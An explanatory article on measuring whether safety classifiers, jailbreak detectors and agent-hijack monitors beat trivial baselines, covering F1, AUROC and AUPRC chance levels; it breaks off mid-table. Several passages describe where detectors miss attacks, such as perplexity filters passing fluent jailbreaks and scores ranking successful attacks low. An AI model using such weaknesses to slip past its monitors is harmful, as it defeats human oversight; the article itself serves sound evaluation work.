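# How to Tell Whether a Safety Classifier Does Better Than Chance

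## What safety classifiers report, and what makes one trivial

A safety classifier is a program that labels a piece of content harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use one classifier to check the user's prompt before the model reads it, another to check the model's answer before the user sees it, and a third to check the record of what an AI agent did with its tools. Guard model, guardrail, detector and monitor are other names for much the same thing. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails against misuse as a function that takes in content and returns either "allow" or "block".

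Developers publish scores for their classifiers, but a program that has learned nothing can also score well. In the R-Judge test, for example, a language model reads stored records of AI agents at work and judges whether each record is unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on F1, the test's headline metric, which runs from 0 to 1. Five of the 21 models they ran scored lower, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Anyone reading a published score therefore needs to know what a program that ignores its input would score on the same test.

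### Three classifiers and what they put out

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a harmful-content filter that accepts text and images. For each input, the filter returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

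A jailbreak detector looks for prompts that try to trick a model into producing what it would otherwise refuse. One of the simplest is the perplexity filter, which flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a set value. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Some attacks append a string of gibberish to a harmful request, which raises its perplexity. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the filter in *Beyond AUROC* on prompts aimed at the model Llama-2. It caught every prompt from SAA, a family of attacks that use such suffixes, but only 25% on average across twelve families, because many jailbreaks are fluent prose.

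The third example is a monitor for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email it will read. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran it on every step of recorded sessions. If the answer is yes for any step, the monitor flags the whole session. Its input includes the tool names and arguments but not what the tools returned, so it does not contain the planted text. Test sets often label sessions in a similar way. In *AgentDoG* (2026), for example, a session counts as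 unsafe if unsafe behavior appears at any point.

### The confusion table

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. A classifier flags 170 prompts, and 80 of those are harmful. Four counts describe everything it did:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
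| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

"Harmful" here means that the test set's label says harmful. Labels can be wrong, and *GLiGuard* (2026), a study of one guard model, attributes a notable part of that model's apparent false positives to debatable labels. The basic metrics all come out of the same four counts:

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | Share of all prompts that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all = 100/1,000 | 0.10 |
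| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | Share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 | 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 | 0.47 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/270 | 0.59 |
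| Accuracy | Share of all prompts with the right label | (TP + TN) / all = 890/1,000 | 0.89 |

Some papers report specificity, which is 1 − FPR (0.90 here), or the false-negative rate, which is 1 − recall (0.20). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (0.85).

Recall uses only the first row of the confusion table and FPR only the second, so adding more harmful prompts of the same kind would not change either. Precision, F1 and accuracy use both rows, so they change with prevalence. Accuracy is misleading even in this small example, because a program that never flags anything would score 0.90, which is higher than the classifier's accuracy.

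The F1 formula omits true negatives. If the test set had 9,000 harmless prompts instead of 900, and the classifier still flagged 90 of them, its FPR would drop from 10% to 1% but its F1 would stay at 0.59. F1 is nonetheless the usual headline number. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis leads its comparison of guard models with an average F1 over three datasets. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, presents F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgment, which is hard to reconcile with the R-Judge result.

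### Thresholds and the two curves

Most detectors compute a score first and flag whatever reaches a threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, scored a set of harmless prompts and put the threshold where only 5% of them came out above it. Raising a threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed harm. If the confusion table above came from a threshold of 0.5, other thresholds on the same 1,000 prompts might give this:

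| Flag if the score is at least | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 360 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each row's recall and FPR form an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve, called the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as one half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.90.

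The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. To get the area under it, the AUPRC, one usually starts at the highest threshold, lowers it step by step, and multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step:

AUPRC = Σ (recall at step k − recall at step k−1) × precision at step k

For the four thresholds above, that is 0.40 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.55. (A real calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold.) The same detector on the same prompts therefore correctly gets 0.90 by one area and 0.55 by the other.

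A classifier that returns only a verdict gives a single point instead of a curve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports such a point for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, which answers "safe" or "unsafe". It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle answer, "Controversial", which gives it two points, depending on whether that answer counts as unsafe. The comparison in *Exstill* (2026) uses whichever reading gives the higher F1 on each benchmark, which amounts to choosing the threshold after seeing the correct labels. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gets a full curve from a model that gives only labels by using the probability the model assigns to its verdict word as the score. By this method, Llama Guard 4 has an AUROC of 0.913 on one task and 0.803 on another.

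### Trivial and degenerate classifiers

A trivial classifier ignores its input. It may flag everything, flag nothing, or flag at random. A program that flags 30% of prompts at random flags about 30% of the harmful prompts and about 30% of the harmless ones, so its recall equals its FPR and it lands on the diagonal of the ROC plot. The always-flag and never-flag classifiers are at the two ends of that diagonal. The chance level is the score a trivial classifier gets on a given metric and test set, and it varies considerably between metrics.

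A degenerate classifier is a detector that processes its input but does no better on a given test than a trivial classifier. The term applies to a detector and a test together, because the same detector can be excellent on other data.

Recall is the easiest metric to fool. On the 1,000 prompts above, the always-flag classifier catches all 100 harmful prompts, for a recall of 100%. It also flags all 900 harmless ones. Someone who sees only the recall cannot tell it from a perfect detector, and some test sets make the distinction impossible. The comparison of guard models in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes two sets of prompt injections, one in English and one in Russian, that contain nothing but attacks. With no harmless prompts there is no FPR to compute, so the comparison gives recall alone. One guard, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, gets 0.90 and 0.91 on the two sets. The always-flag classifier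 would get 1.00 on both. (The same comparison does give false-positive rates on other sets, and a reader should look there.)

Recall can't be interpreted without the FPR. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) calls recall the critical metric for safety applications, arguing that missing harmful content is the riskier error. That may well be true, and it is a reason to want high recall at a tolerable FPR.

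### Four ways to be degenerate

| Failure | What the detector does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant output | Flags almost everything or almost nothing | Recall and FPR together, both near 1 or both near 0 |
| Random ranking | Gives scores that have nothing to do with harm | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Backwards ranking | Tends to score harmful examples below harmless ones | AUROC well below 0.5 |
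| Dataset cue | Responds to some accident of the test set's construction | A further test, on other data or against a very simple model |

Llama-3.1-8B comes close to constant output on R-Judge, calling nearly every record unsafe, including 96% of the safe ones. Wang, Han and colleagues report a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which implies a recall of about 1.00. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its F1 is about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records but missed more of the unsafe ones, so its F1 of 0.702 is nearly the same as Llama's.

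Sometimes a classifier misses attacks only because of where its threshold is set. MTK is a jailbreak detector that uses a language model's internal activity. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on Llama-2, it caught only 11% of prompts from the SAA attack family at an FPR of 5.4%, although its AUROC for that family was 0.942. Lowering the threshold until the FPR reached 7.6% raised detection to 100%, because the missed prompts had scored just below the original threshold.

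If a detector ranks sessions at random, no threshold will make it better than chance. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of actual agents. All five had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. One of them, a logistic regression, flagged 22.4% of the benign sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. Its precision was 0.85, which is no better than chance because 85% of the test sessions were hijacked.

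A detector that consistently scores attacks below harmless prompts still separates the two. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted a detector called HiddenDetect to Llama-3 and found an AUROC of 0.090 on the SAA family, meaning that an attack outscored a harmless prompt in about 9% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.91 on that family, but it would also reverse the ranking on families that the detector ranks correctly. The average AUROC over all twelve families was 0.591, which on its own would suggest a weak detector and hide the reversal on SAA.

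The direction of a ranking can also depend on what the label means. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a score computed from a model's internal attention patterns. On prompts disguised with jailbreak techniques, it separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.803. They then ran the 100 disguised harmful prompts on the target model, and 27 produced harmful output. The score tended to rank these 27 below the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220. A filter that blocked about 5% of benign prompts let through 23 of the 27 successful attacks, so the 0.803 is a very poor measure of protection against attacks that work. The filter still did better than blocking at random, because most benign prompts scored even lower than the successful attacks.

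No metric on the original test set can expose a detector's reliance on a dataset cue, because the cue does separate the two classes there. One of the five detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested was a plain word-frequency model. On held-out AgentDrift sessions it had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms. On AgentDojo its AUROC was 0.520, and at the same threshold it flagged nothing. It had learned, among other things, to use the string "2026", which occurred in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. A drop on new data does not by itself prove that a detector relied on a cue, because the new sessions may differ in ways that would also hurt a detector that used no such cue. Here the template words in the training data make the case for reliance on a cue much stronger.

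## The score a trivial classifier gets on each metric

Checking a published score starts with the prevalence of the test set, because several chance levels depend on it. Most papers give it indirectly, as counts of harmful and harmless examples in an appendix. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, list 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless prompts for ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot. Its prevalence is therefore 362/2,853, or 12.7%. If a paper omits the counts but gives precision, recall and FPR for the same test set, those three determine the prevalence:

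π / (1 − π) = precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / recall

For the 1,000 prompts in the previous section, that is 0.47/0.53 × 0.10/0.80, or about 0.11, so π is 0.10. The counts must cover only the examples the paper tested, because many papers use only a sample of a public dataset.

With the prevalence in hand, a reader can look up what each trivial classifier would score. In the last column, p is the probability that a random flagger flags any given example:

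| Metric | Always flag | Never flag | Flag at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | π | 1 − π | πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) |
| Recall | 1 | 0 | p |
| Precision | π | undefined | π |
| F1 | 2π/(1 + π) | 0 | 2pπ/(p + π) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | undefined, usually set to 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 | 0 |

The random column gives long-run values for p between 0 and 1, and scores from single runs on a small test set will vary around them. The values in the table are for test sets that contain both harmful and harmless examples.

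A classifier that never flags anything has undefined precision, because the formula gives 0/0. Its F1 depends on how the formula is written. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) points out that the harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined when there are no true positives, while the version with counts, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), gives 0.

### Metrics whose chance level stays put

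Youden's J is recall minus FPR and ranges from −1 to 1. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled, (1 + J)/2. A random flagger that flags each item with probability p has recall p and FPR p, so its J is 0 at any prevalence. The classifier from the previous section, with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, has a J of 0.70.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdict and label, with each coded as 0 or 1:

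MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

If a classifier always gives the same verdict, the numerator and one of the factors under the root are both zero, so the MCC is undefined. Otherwise the MCC has the same sign as J and is zero exactly when J is. Its nonzero values also depend on prevalence. The example classifier has an MCC of 0.56 at a prevalence of 10%, but with the same recall and FPR it would have 0.70 at 50% and 0.23 at 1%. A reader can compare an MCC with zero on any test set, but should be cautious about comparing MCCs from test sets with different prevalences.

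Accuracy has no such fixed reference point. The best trivial accuracy is the larger of π and 1 − π, and some real detectors score below it. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on a sample of 270 ToxicChat conversations. ShieldGemma-2B, the smallest version of Google's guard model, had an accuracy of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.04. That accuracy implies about 97 errors. Since F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + errors), there were only about 2 true positives, so the sample contained at most about 100 harmful conversations. A classifier that never flags anything would therefore have an accuracy of at least 0.63. Llama Guard 3 (0.61), xGuard (0.62) and ShieldGemma-27B (0.57) all scored lower.

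### Why always-flag is the baseline for F1

The F1 of a random flagger follows from the confusion table. Written as shares of the whole test set, its true positives are πp. Everything it flags, TP + FP, is p, and everything harmful, TP + FN, is π. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the sum of those two, so

F1 = 2pπ / (p + π)

The derivative with respect to p is 2π²/(p + π)², which is positive for every p, so flagging more at random always raises F1. This happens because recall rises while precision stays at π. F1 is highest at p = 1, where the random flagger is the always-flag classifier and F1 = 2π/(1 + π). Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, derive this result for all F-scores, which weight precision and recall differently, and conclude that the baseline to beat is the always-flag classifier rather than any random one.

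| Prevalence | F1, flag half at random | F1, always flag | Best trivial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An F1 of 0.80 is therefore a strong result at a prevalence of 7%, but at 90% it is lower than the always-flag classifier's score. Flipping a fair coin gives an F1 of 0.5 only on a balanced test set, where the always-flag classifier gets 0.67. People often mistakenly treat 0.5 as the chance level for F1 because it is the chance level for AUROC.

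The baseline also affects how people tune detectors. Lipton and colleagues consider a detector that gives every example the same score, so the only decision left is how many examples to flag. If the test set has *a* harmful examples and the detector flags *c*, the expected F1 is 2cπ/(a + c), which rises with *c*. Expected F1 is therefore highest when the detector flags everything, even if harmful examples are very rare, and they regard this as undesirable.

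### F1 with the threshold chosen on the test set

Some papers report the best F1 that a detector reaches at any threshold. With a threshold at or below the lowest score in the test set, the detector flags everything, so a search that includes this threshold returns at least 2π/(1 + π), however bad the scores are. At a prevalence of 90%, a random number generator gets a best F1 of at least 0.947. It will often get slightly more, because the search also finds thresholds that happen to do well on those particular examples.

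The guarantee no longer holds if the threshold is chosen on data other than the test set. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a study of a moderation filter for Arabic and English, chose the threshold for each model that maximized F1 on training data and used it on all benchmarks. A detector with useless scores could then do worse than always-flag on the test set.

Maximizing F1 tends to favor low thresholds even for good detectors. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Fatehkia and colleagues searched for thresholds for ShieldGemma and got 0.14 for the 2B version and 0.17 for the 9B.

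The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages F1 in the same way as *Exstill*, counting "Controversial" as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the higher F1. This is a milder form of test-set tuning. Flagging every input is not one of the two options, so a model tuned this way can still score below a classifier that flags everything.

### A comparison over eight test sets

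Chrabąszcz and colleagues compare their own detector with several guard models on eight sets of prompts and lead with the average F1. They also publish the class counts, which makes it easy to add a column for the always-flag classifier. All F1 values here are in percent:

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Always flag | ShieldGemma-9B | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 233 | 126 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 89.8 |
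| HarmBench | 239 | 0 | 100.0 | 69.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 1,158 | 47.4 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| ToxicChat | 362 | 2,491 | 22.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 70.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 754 | 945 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 76.8 | 88.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 | 95.0 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 97.1 |
| XSTest | 197 | 249 | 61.3 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 95.3 |
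| Average | | | 70.8 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 88.9 |

ShieldGemma-9B's average F1 of 73.1 is only 2.3 points above the 70.8 that flagging every prompt would give. It trails always-flag on five of the eight sets and makes up the difference on the other three. WildGuard, the best of the existing guard models in the comparison, beats always-flag on all six sets that contain harmless prompts. Its 97.1 on WildJailbreak is only 2.1 points above always-flag, while its 70.1 on ToxicChat is 47.6 points above. A reader who ranked those two results by F1 alone would probably misjudge where WildGuard improves most on always-flag.

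### Test sets with only harmful examples

Two of the eight sets contain no harmless prompts at all, although the paper's main text describes the sets as having both kinds. On such a set a false positive is impossible. Precision is 1 as soon as the detector flags anything, and F1 becomes a function of recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

When every prompt in a test set is harmful, F1 is always at least as high as recall. ShieldGemma-9B scored 69.0 on HarmBench by catching 126 of 239 harmful prompts (53%), and 91.3 on SimpleSafetyTests by catching 84 of 100. A fair coin would score about 67 on either set. FPR, balanced accuracy, J and the MCC are undefined on both sets because neither contains safe prompts.

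Suleymanov and colleagues report accuracy next to F1, which makes the inflation visible. Their AdvBenchM set has 50 examples, all harmful, so accuracy on it is simply recall. ShieldGemma-2B has an accuracy of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.51, and ShieldGemma-27B has 0.46 and 0.63. The paper calls its F1 "macro-averaged", which here must mean averaged over datasets, because 0.51 is the F1 that a recall of 0.34 gives for the harmful class alone. The term can also mean the average of the F1s for the harmful and harmless classes. Under that definition, always-flag would get π/(1 + π), half the usual value, because its F1 on the harmless class is zero.

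Current papers commonly report F1 on all-harmful sets. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports F1 for the unsafe class on benchmarks that include SimpleSafetyTests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) averages F1 over seven sets of prompts, including SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, and lists 100 on SimpleSafetyTests as the best result for both of its models. It acknowledges that many models are close to the ceiling on these two sets. Leaving them out lowers the average of the smaller HaloGuard from 90.9 to 87.5, that of its strongest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, from 87.0 to 82.1, and that of LlamaGuard4 from 75.9 to 67.2. Including the two sets therefore raises all three averages but narrows HaloGuard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen.

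In *GLiGuard*, the all-harmful sets influenced the detector's design. The model gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and also predicts categories of harm. An optional rule flags a prompt if it gets any harmful category, even when the main verdict is "safe". Because the rule can only add flags, it cannot lower the score on a set without harmless prompts. It raised the average F1 over five sets from 87.0 to 87.7, and the developers adopted it for that reason. The gain came almost entirely from the two all-harmful sets, SimpleSafetyTests (up 4.3 points) and HarmBench (up 3.2). On the three sets with harmless prompts, the average fell from 82.0 to 80.6. An operator who cares mostly about recall might still want the extra flags, but the average F1 is poor evidence for adding them, since false alarms are impossible on two of the five sets.

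The same dataset name can refer to data with one class or two. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, but researchers also use the name for sets of model responses, some of which are harmless.

On a set with only harmless examples, recall is undefined and F1 is useless, because it is 0 if there are any false alarms and undefined if there are none. Chrabąszcz and colleagues handle this properly by reporting the true-negative rate (1 − FPR) on their seven sets of ordinary prompts, such as school math problems and coding tasks.

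HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of guard models, computes F1 by default. It instead uses recall and the false-negative rate for datasets with only unsafe examples, and the FPR and true-negative rate for datasets with only safe ones. For its rankings, it scores a model on each dataset by the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR. A classifier that always flags or never flags gets 0. One that flags at random with probability p gets 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, regardless of prevalence. HiveTrace does not publish sample sizes or confidence intervals for the leaderboard, and it warns that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

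### When a detector scores below always-flag

An F1 above the always-flag value, 2π/(1 + π), shows that a detector does better than chance on that test, apart from sampling error. Recall cannot exceed 1, so the detector's precision must be higher than π, which happens only if it flags harmful examples at a higher rate than harmless ones, making its J positive. A lower F1 doesn't show whether the detector does better than chance.

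A detector with a lower F1 than always-flag may be better or worse than chance. Flach and Kull observe that any detector whose precision or recall is below the prevalence π has a lower F1 than always-flag. Precision below π means that the detector flags harmless examples at a higher rate than harmful ones, which is worse than chance. Recall below π may only mean that it flags few examples. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags 40% of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones has a J of 0.40, yet its F1 is 0.57, below the 0.67 for flagging everything. A detector with no false alarms beats always-flag on F1 only if its recall exceeds the prevalence, which on WildJailbreak means a recall above 90.5%. The five models that fell below always-flag on R-Judge were also better than chance.

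Llama Guard 3's low F1 of 67.8 on WildJailbreak doesn't show whether it did better than chance. The set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so false alarms barely affect the score. An F1 of 67.8 implies a recall of 51% if the false-positive rate (FPR) was 0 and 57% if it was 100%. In the first case, Llama Guard 3 would be a useful detector that misses about half the attacks, and in the second it would do far worse than a coin flip. It would match chance at an FPR of 54%, where recall is also 54%. Deciding whether it beat chance on this set therefore requires its FPR on the 210 harmless prompts.

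## Reading a precision-recall curve against its baseline

F1 describes a detector at a single threshold. To cover every threshold, papers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), whose chance level also depends on prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.60 is a strong result on a test set where 5% of the examples are harmful, but it is what random scores would get, on average, on a test set where 60% are harmful.

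To see why, suppose a detector gives every prompt a random score. At any threshold it flags prompts at random, so its precision is π whatever its recall. The precision-recall curve is therefore a horizontal line at height π, and the area under it is π. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives the same value by integration, along with an AUROC of 1/2 for the same random test.

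### Adding the line to a published plot

If a published plot omits the baseline, a reader can calculate π from the class counts and draw a horizontal line at that height. Without the counts, the reader can use the precision at the right-hand end of the curve, which equals π because the detector flags everything there. Some plots stop as soon as recall reaches 1, before the detector has flagged every harmless example, so the end of the curve gives only an upper limit on π. If the vertical axis starts at 0.5, the baseline may be off the plot.

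Published tables need the same check. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) described a moderation classifier for Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They collected 138,000 forum comments and had three language models label them. The labels marked 8,375 comments as unsafe, or 6.15% of the data by their figures. They chose the AUPRC because the classes were so unequal, but their results table has no row for chance.

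The baseline depends on which comments were in the test set. For the safe-or-unsafe classifier, Foo and Khoo trained only on the 99,597 comments whose label all three models agreed on. If they restricted the test set in the same way, its prevalence was about 8.41%. The last two columns divide each AUPRC by the two possible baselines:

| Detector | AUPRC | Ratio if π = 6.15% | Ratio if π = 8.41% |
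|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.819 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.675 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.588 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.459 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Ridge classifier on SingBERT | 0.194 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Ridge classifier on HateBERT | 0.083 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

SingBERT and HateBERT are older language models that turn a comment into numbers for a simple classifier to use. Measured against the higher baseline, the classifier that uses HateBERT is no better than random scores. LionGuard is far above chance against either baseline.

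Foo and Khoo also scored detectors on seven categories of harm, each with its own baseline. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 0.081 on harassment, close to HateBERT's 0.083 on unsafe text in general. But only 101 comments, or 0.07%, were labeled as harassment, so 0.081 is over 100 times the baseline.

One detector in the same paper is almost exactly on the baseline. Foo and Khoo tried Llama 2 as a fourth labeler on 200 comments, of which 143 were unsafe. It had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.730, while the prevalence was 0.715. Those figures imply that it flagged about 53 of the 57 safe comments. Foo and Khoo dropped it after noticing that it called nearly everything unsafe. The successor paper, *LionGuard 2* (2025), reports its results as F1, for which the baseline is a classifier that flags everything.

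### The area that even a backwards ranking gets

A detector can score below the baseline, but only to a limited extent. In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) showed that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible on a given test set. Their example has 100 positive and 200 negative examples. A precision of 0.2 means four false alarms for every correct flag. At that precision, a recall of 0.2 requires 80 false alarms, and a recall of 0.5 requires 200, which is every negative in the set. A recall of 0.6 would require 240 false alarms, which is impossible with only 200 negatives.

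In general, the false positives cannot exceed the number of harmless examples, so at recall r

precision ≥ πr / (1 − π + πr)

A perfectly backwards ranking, which puts every harmless example above every harmful one, follows this limit exactly. Integrating it from r = 0 to r = 1 gives the lowest possible area:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

| Prevalence | Backwards ranking | Random ranking |
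|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 |

When harm is rare, the minimum AUPRC is about half the prevalence, which is too small to matter much. It matters a great deal when most of the test set is harmful. In the AgentDojo test described earlier, 85% of the sessions were hijacked, so a monitor that ranked every benign session above every hijacked one would still have an AUPRC of 0.66.

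The problem gets worse when an evaluation covers only the high-recall part of the curve. At 50% prevalence, a backwards ranking gets 31% of the available area over the whole curve, but 47% of the area available between recall 0.8 and 1.

Boyd and colleagues also looked at averaging AUPRC over several tasks. One set of tasks on film data included predicting gender, with a prevalence near 50%, and genre, with a prevalence near 5%. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than chance on the first and fairly high on the second, but the two scores count equally in an average.

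### When a useless detector gets more than π

The baseline of π holds only if the software calculates the area correctly. A common mistake is to connect neighboring points with straight lines, even though precision does not change linearly with recall. The example detector from the first section had 40 true positives and 9 false positives at a threshold of 0.9, and 80 true positives and 90 false positives at a threshold of 0.5. Halfway between, with 60 true positives and 49.5 false positives, precision is 0.55, but a straight line gives 0.64.

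Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the correct formula. With x true positives more than at point A, on the way to point B,

precision = (TP_A + x) / [TP_A + x + FP_A + x(FP_B − FP_A)/(TP_B − TP_A)]

The error is largest for detectors with few distinct scores. If a detector gives every prompt the same score, its curve has only one real point, at recall 1 and precision π. Some software adds a starting point at recall 0 and precision 1, regardless of the data. A straight line between the two points gives an area of (1 + π)/2, which is 0.525 at 5% prevalence, even though the detector provides no information.

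Drawing straight lines between points also inflates the area under the curve for guard models that return only a verdict. For a model with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 at 10% prevalence, average precision (the step-by-step sum from the first section) is 0.40, and the correct interpolation gives 0.41. Straight lines from the added starting point give 0.65.

Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested ten tools that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. For a blood-cell classifier that gave only yes-or-no answers, the tools produced six different values between 0.416 and 0.684. Values were generally lowest when tools used average precision and highest when they joined the curve's points with straight lines. In a contest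 to predict a pregnancy complication, the choice of tool and settings moved one team from first place to last of thirteen. Chen and colleagues recommend avoiding straight lines and reporting the tool, its version and its method. Without that information, an AUPRC for a guard model that gives only verdicts is hard to interpret.

Small test sets also raise the chance level, even with correct software. Suppose a test set has one harmful and one harmless example. A random ranking has an equal chance of putting the harmful example first, which gives an average precision of 1, or second, which gives 0.5. The expected value is therefore 0.75, although the prevalence is 0.5. It is higher because average precision uses the precision only at ranks where a harmful example occurs, and that example counts toward the precision there.

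The derivation in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) leads to an exact value for a complete ranking of N examples, m of them harmful:

expected average precision = [H + (N − H)(m − 1)/(N − 1)] / N

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With 200 examples, half of them harmful, this is 0.512, the value that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) also gives for that case. With 20 examples and two harmful ones, it is 0.22, more than twice the prevalence.

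The number of harmful examples matters more than the size of the whole set. Foo and Khoo held out 15% of their data for testing, which would leave about 15 harassment comments among about 20,700. With so few, the expected chance level is about 0.0012 instead of 0.0007. The Moderation API's 0.081 is still far higher, but a score of 0.002 would be weak evidence that a classifier does better than chance.

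### Three ways to correct for the baseline

The simplest correction is the ratio AUPRC/π, used in the LionGuard table above, which is 1 at chance. Another is the rescaled AUPRC,

(AUPRC − π) / (1 − π)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Flach and Kull change the axes of the curve instead. They replace precision and recall with

precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision]

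recall gain = (recall − π) / [(1 − π) × recall]

Each gain is 0 when the original precision or recall equals π, and 1 when it equals 1. The precision-recall-gain curve plots precision gain against recall gain, ignoring negative values. A random ranking has a precision gain of 0 throughout, so the area under its curve is 0. Whatever the prevalence, every point with the same F1 as the always-flag classifier lies on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Points on this plot can correctly be joined by straight lines, which removes the interpolation problem.

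The detector from the first section, with an AUPRC of 0.55 at 10% prevalence, can serve as an example. Its ratio is 0.55/0.10, or 5.5, and its rescaled AUPRC is 0.45/0.90, or 0.50. The gains at its four thresholds are:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Recall gain | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
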